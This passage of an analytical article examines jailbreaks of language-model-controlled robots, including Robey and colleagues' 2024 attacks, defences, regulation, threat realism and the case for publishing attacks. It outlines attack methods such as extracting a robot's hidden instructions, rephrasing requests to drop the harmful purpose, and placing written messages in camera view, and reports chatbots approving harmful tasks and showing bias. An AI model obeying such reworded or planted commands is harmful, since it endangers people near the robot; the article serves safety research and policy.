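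Hakki Sevil, a robotics researcher at the University of West Florida who had no part in the 2024 experiments, drew a different lesson from them. He told Choi that human oversight is important in sensitive settings because LLMs "lack real understanding of context or consequences". A supervisor could catch a bad plan before the robot starts, but would often be too slow to stop a pour. The supervisor would also have to be someone other than the user, since the user may be the one jailbreaking the robot. Sevil saw a longer-term goal in models that understand intent and surroundings, which is close to what Robey now wants.

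These designs can work together, as their makers often say. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* presents its guard as an extra layer that can't replace certified low-level mechanisms or human oversight.

### Regulation and competition over safety

These safeguards help only if manufacturers include them. Speaking about AI companies in general, Robey told *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in October 2025 that regulation and incentives would help. He hoped pressure from legislators would start a "race to the top" in which companies competed over safety as they now do over capabilities.

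Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, that robots need their own safeguards. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. They reviewed rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found that the relevant rules mostly cover self-driving cars, drones and conventional machines. The EU's Machinery Regulation comes close to a hard physical constraint in law, because it forbids a machine to act outside its "defined task and movement space". That rule suits a factory arm better than a household robot, which is appealing because nobody has to define its tasks in advance.

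Their main proposal is for national bodies to certify these systems before the public can use them. Manufacturers would disclose how they trained a system, how it performed in safety tests and which settings they designed it for, and governments could then restrict it to those settings. An autonomous limousine would face stricter tests than a toy. The paper also calls for industry standards that cover jailbreaking, and for "black boxes" that record a robot's sensor data and, if possible, its reasoning in the minutes before an accident. Existing rules on such records are inconsistent, since the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep safety data for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months.

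It is also unsettled whether the person who gave the command, the software developer or the manufacturer would be liable for an injury. Perlo and colleagues cite one possible model, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes a designated company answerable while a car drives itself.

Context is a problem for certification too, because no test can include every kitchen. Perlo and colleagues accept that the evidence will increasingly have to be statistical. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than one of 1,000 dangerous situations, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The simulated tests of CORE included 30 unsafe trials, and CORE failed two of them.

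In the paper, Perlo and colleagues consider several objections. Customers might reward safe robots without any new law, much as Apple uses privacy to sell phones, but they reply that the rush to sell could outweigh this incentive. Weak batteries and a limited range of motion also contain the danger for now, but they point out that further research may remove these limits. They also respond to the suggestion that safer LLMs would solve the problem, arguing that robots also need safeguards in how companies build and deploy them.

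Some evidence suggests that the market alone won't lead companies to compete on safety. *The case for physical ai safety* counts more than $18.7 billion raised for robot foundation models and almost no dedicated funding for their safety, though its authors were seeking donations for such work. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on an economic model that suggests the same about AI companies in general.

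Mandatory certification would be hard to pass in the United States, where AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* finds little political support for safety mandates and strong industry resistance. It recommends tax credits and preferential government purchasing, which would provide the incentives Robey wants but not the compulsory tests.

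## How realistic the threats are

When Robey and colleagues published their attacks in 2024, they wrote that this technology did not pose a truly catastrophic risk "yet". Their reasons were that the three systems couldn't reason well enough to do harm without close prompting, and that an attacker needed physical access to the Jackal or the Go2.

A robot could cause serious harm that is not "catastrophic", such as badly burning someone. Robey repeated the concession in his essay, but he also wrote that defences were urgently needed. He found the Go2 the most concerning of the three robots because police already used it and it had reached war zones. The reports he cited from Ukraine described it collecting data, carrying cargo and doing surveillance.

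### Headlines and retellings

Other people's accounts tended to leave out the concessions. Dolphins only wrote driving plans for short video clips, but Choi opened the *IEEE Spectrum* article by writing that researchers could manipulate "self-driving systems into colliding with pedestrians". The same opening said they could send robot dogs to look for places to detonate bombs, though in the published example the wheeled Jackal did this. No vehicle was involved and nothing was damaged, but Techlicious, a consumer technology site, described Dolphins as a vehicle that researchers had tricked into hitting pedestrians, under a heading about "the damage they caused".

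Robey's co-authors and their university have also overstated the results. In June 2026, Barez wrote that he and his colleagues had got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as the best places for an explosive. Barez co-wrote the 2026 article but not the 2024 paper. He was probably describing the 2024 trials, and if so, he combined trials of two different robots. The Jackal, a laboratory vehicle, chose a spot near a person at a desk, while the robot dog walked a metre and sat down.

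In 2024, Penn Engineering quoted Pappas as saying that language models were "just not safe enough" at the time to be part of physical machines. By April 2026, it was describing "extreme danger to humans" and saying that researchers had persuaded a chatbot to deliver an explosive device, although no trial had used one.

Outside experts also took the threat seriously. Amin Karbasi, a Yale professor and chief scientist at the AI security company Robust Intelligence, told Choi that the work brought the potential harm of jailbreaking "to an entirely new level" and that LLM-controlled robots could pose "a serious, tangible threat". Like Robey, he had a commercial interest in AI security. He described what a jailbroken robot could do but didn't estimate how often anyone would try it. Hakki Sevil, the other outside researcher in Choi's article, didn't dispute the results.

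### Misuse without a jailbreak

A person who already has a robot can often do harm with it directly, so a jailbreak adds little. In his essay, Robey uses the Thermonator to show how dangerous such robots can be. It is a Go2 with a flamethrower that can shoot flames up to 30 feet, and in 2024 it cost less than $10,000. But its owner can control it through a phone app, so someone who wants to burn down a shed with it doesn't need to trick a language model. Likewise, anyone who can strap a bomb to a robot dog can probably also steer the dog to the target.

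A recent German case may have been misuse of this kind. In October 2026, police confiscated a robot that had allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl, and they were investigating whether young men had been controlling it, according to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Humanoid Robot Gropes Teen Girl; German Police Probe* (2026) reported that the suspected owner, also 16, and a 19-year-old companion had allegedly filmed the incident. If they were steering the robot, a model that refused every harmful request would have made no difference. A hard limit that kept the robot's hands away from people might have helped, if the owner couldn't switch it off.

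The people who can talk to a robot aren't always the people who can steer it. A hotel guest or hospital visitor might be able to ask a robot for help while only the staff have its controls. A jailbreak would give that guest or visitor much more control over the robot.

A jailbreak can also reduce the skill and attention an attacker needs. Someone steering a robot by hand has to watch it the whole time, whereas the jailbroken Jackal used its map to find a person by itself. This advantage was small in 2024 because the robots could do little on their own, but it will grow as they become more capable.

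### Staged tasks and real attackers

Predicting how many people jailbroken robots will hurt requires knowing the attack success rate, how many people will try an attack, and how often a successful attack injures someone. The 2024 trials did not measure the last two because the researchers staged the tasks themselves. A successful attack may not injure anyone, since a person in the path of a slow robot dog can usually step aside.

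The attack on the Go2 also took preparation, probably more than a bored teenager would do. Robey and his colleagues first obtained the robot's hidden instructions, then developed their requests on a computer and read them aloud to the robot through its app.

But the teenager wouldn't need technical knowledge, because asking again without mentioning the harmful purpose nearly always worked. The staged tasks are therefore decent evidence of how easy the attacks were in 2024, but much weaker evidence about motives and injuries.

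Such tests may also justify action before anyone knows how common attacks will be. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) compares robots to aircraft. If a critical part fails in a handful of early tests, engineers assume it is unsafe until they have fixed it and tested it thoroughly, even if they don't know how many planes would crash. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to put a robot among the public, though it can't be used to estimate how many injuries to expect each year.

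### Ordinary errors

Robots can also hurt people when nobody is attacking them, and this may turn out to be the bigger problem. Azeem and colleagues studied harmful instructions from users who mean harm, users who don't realise that a task is harmful, and users who misspeak. In one of their examples, a user misspeaks and causes a robot to contaminate food-processing machinery.

The researchers tested four chatbots available in December 2023 on 31 harmful tasks and on ordinary ones such as making coffee and washing dishes. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of what the robot saw. In the first version of the test, the chatbot rated each task as acceptable or unacceptable and judged how feasible it was. In the second, it judged only feasibility. Each chatbot went through each version once.

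| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable, out of 31 | Failures for rating harmful tasks feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat, with Llama 2 | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, with GPT-3.5 | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot, with GPT-4 | 1 | 4 |

The only harmful task that all four approved was taking away someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, without permission. A well-meaning person might give a robot that command while tidying a room, and obeying it would leave the wheelchair's owner stranded.

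The chatbots' answers also depended on wording. All four rejected "sexual predation" by name, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat approved a description of it in which the robot would regularly photograph a shower room. Robey found something similar with robots that refused a harmful purpose and then agreed to the movement needed to carry it out.

Azeem and colleagues also tested an older GPT-3.5 model and Mistral 7B for discrimination. GPT-3.5 rated blind, mute and paralysed people as less trustworthy to work with. When Mistral 7B had to choose a robot's facial expression, it chose disgust for people described as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. These users had asked for nothing harmful, so refusing harmful requests wouldn't have protected them.

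The study is weaker evidence about physical harm than its title suggests. It involved no robots, and a chatbot that rates a task as acceptable in a table might still refuse to do it. The feasibility ratings are even weaker evidence, because Azeem and colleagues count "feasible" as a form of approval, though a task can be feasible without being acceptable. The chatbots are also three years old, and the one with GPT-4, the most advanced model of the four, approved only one harmful task.

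As with Robey's work, the publicity overstated the experiment. Lindahl (2025), announcing the study for Carnegie Mellon, wrote that robots had failed the tests and that the team had tested scenarios such as helping someone in a kitchen. Azeem told Lindahl that an AI system directing a robot around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug. The 2026 trials by Sun and colleagues on real robot arms support that view better, because the models carried out dangerous tasks that they usually refused in text.

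The Physical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation that wants to train researchers in robot safety, disputes the claim that ordinary errors matter most. It argued in 2026 that manufacturers will have to fix common errors anyway, because robot foundation models typically succeed at 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests and hardly anyone will buy a home robot that fails that often. The institute worries more about robots that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm.

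Attackers are worth taking seriously because they can look for the one case that the manufacturer didn't test, whereas accidents happen in all sorts of circumstances and are mostly harmless. But market pressure won't necessarily lead manufacturers to prevent rare accidents either, and a test of how well a robot tidies a room could easily miss the wheelchair example.

The institute also argues that robot safety is neglected. Researchers have studied safe robots for decades, but mostly machines with narrow jobs and a clear definition of safety. A factory robot, for example, must not hit anyone who enters its work area. Far fewer researchers have studied the safety of general-purpose models. The survey by Gong and colleagues suggests that jailbroken robots are no longer an obscure subject, but the institute is probably right that safety research is small compared with the investment in new robots.

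Neglect is a reason to think an extra researcher could do a lot of good, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is. The institute concedes that, for now, it would be easier for an AI system to get a person to do something in the physical world than to do it with a robot.

### Robots in use by December 2026

Far more people can get a capable robot now than in 2024, though nobody knows exactly how many robots there are. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) reported a higher figure from the head of a Chinese industry body.

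Counterpoint Research, a market research company, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in those six months, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. By the end of September, its total for the year had passed 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Agibot and Unitree, the maker of the Go2, hold about three-quarters of the market.

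These figures are a poor guide to the number of robots that someone could jailbreak. They count shipped humanoids, whether or not a language model runs them, and leave out robot dogs and delivery robots. Some of the humanoids are also used outside the home. 廖, for example, described robots working on trial factory lines.

The robots have also improved physically. Barez recounted that a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with more than two and a half hours the year before. The robot followed a mapped track in its own lane with a support crew behind it, so the race did little to test how it would cope with a crowded room.

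Wider use of robots weakens one of Robey's two reassurances, that an attacker needs physical access. This was a serious barrier when the robot was in a university laboratory, but it hardly hinders the owner of a household robot or a visitor who is allowed to talk to it.

Remote attacks are plausible, though the 2024 trials didn't demonstrate one on a robot. The Go2 relied on a phone app and a model in the cloud, and an intruder might take over that kind of account or connection. Robey and colleagues suggested that future attackers might intercept instructions and sensor readings passing between a robot's parts. In principle, someone could also leave a written message where a robot's camera would see it.

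A remote intruder who gains control of a robot's motors can bypass the language model and doesn't need a jailbreak. Jailbreaking matters when the intruder can only send the model messages, so ordinary computer security may do as much to prevent remote attacks as making the model better at refusing harmful requests.

### The injury record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a jailbroken robot injuring anyone. The incidents that have made the news look different:

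- A humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration, as Herda (2026), in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*, reported in June.
- An Arizona woman sued a food delivery company, alleging that its robot had repeatedly struck and injured her, according to Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*. A New Jersey man also planned to sue over an alleged collision between a robot and his bicycle.
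- In the German case, police suspected that people might have been controlling the robot.

A few news stories don't show how common each kind of harm is, and some of them report only allegations. Still, they fit the view that malfunctions and direct misuse are the more immediate problems.

No one is known to have been injured by a jailbroken robot, which is somewhat reassuring because Robey's results have been public for more than two years. But such an injury could go unrecognized, since a jailbroken robot that knocks someone over might look exactly like a faulty one. Investigators could tell them apart only if the manufacturer had kept a record of the commands, which is a good argument for the "black boxes" that Perlo and colleagues propose.

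### Publishing the attacks

Robey and his co-authors shared their findings with leading AI companies and the three manufacturers before publishing them. They thanked the manufacturers for thoughtful discussions, although none of the three answered Choi's request for comment. The researchers also acknowledged that the argument against publishing might be stronger for robots than for chatbots, because the results could help someone cause physical harm.

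Robey justifies jailbreaking robots by arguing that researchers can't design strong defences until they have found strong attacks. In his essay, he cites two precedents. Attacks on image-recognition systems in the 2010s led directly to better defences, and the best protections for chatbots later relied on data from jailbreaks.

The precedents support using attacks to train and test defences. RoboGuard's makers, for example, needed jailbreaks to show that it could stop a jailbroken planner. But some defences, such as speed limits and RoboGuard's checks on a robot's plan, don't depend on knowing the attack. Robey wants these kinds of physical and context-aware safeguards, so his claim holds better for testing defences than for designing them.

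Researchers who find an attack could give manufacturers the full details and publish only the results. But then other researchers couldn't easily check the work or reuse it, as Yeke and colleagues did with RoboPAIR. Secrecy would also have achieved little here, because the simplest method worked almost as well as RoboPAIR and many people would have thought of it on their own.

A bigger weakness is that publishing jailbreaks may help robots less than it helped chatbots. A chatbot's developer can use new jailbreaks to retrain its own model. Robey and colleagues pointed out that most robot companies rent a model from another developer. These companies may be unable to retrain it, and the developer may have little interest in retraining it for one robot. An attack could therefore become public long before any customer's robot is safer.

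Calling the need for defences urgent was consistent with calling publication safe if "urgent" meant that defences take years to build and that work should start before the robots become dangerous. On that view, 2024 was a good time to publish, because an attacker could do little with the results and defenders had time to use them. Robey and colleagues gave similar reasoning, but it is harder to reconcile with their emphasis on robots already in police and military use, which suggests that the danger had arrived.

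The justification for publishing these attacks also gets weaker as robots improve. In 2024, Robey could say that the robots were too limited for the attacks to do much damage, but that won't justify publishing a working attack on a robot that can use a knife or lift a patient.
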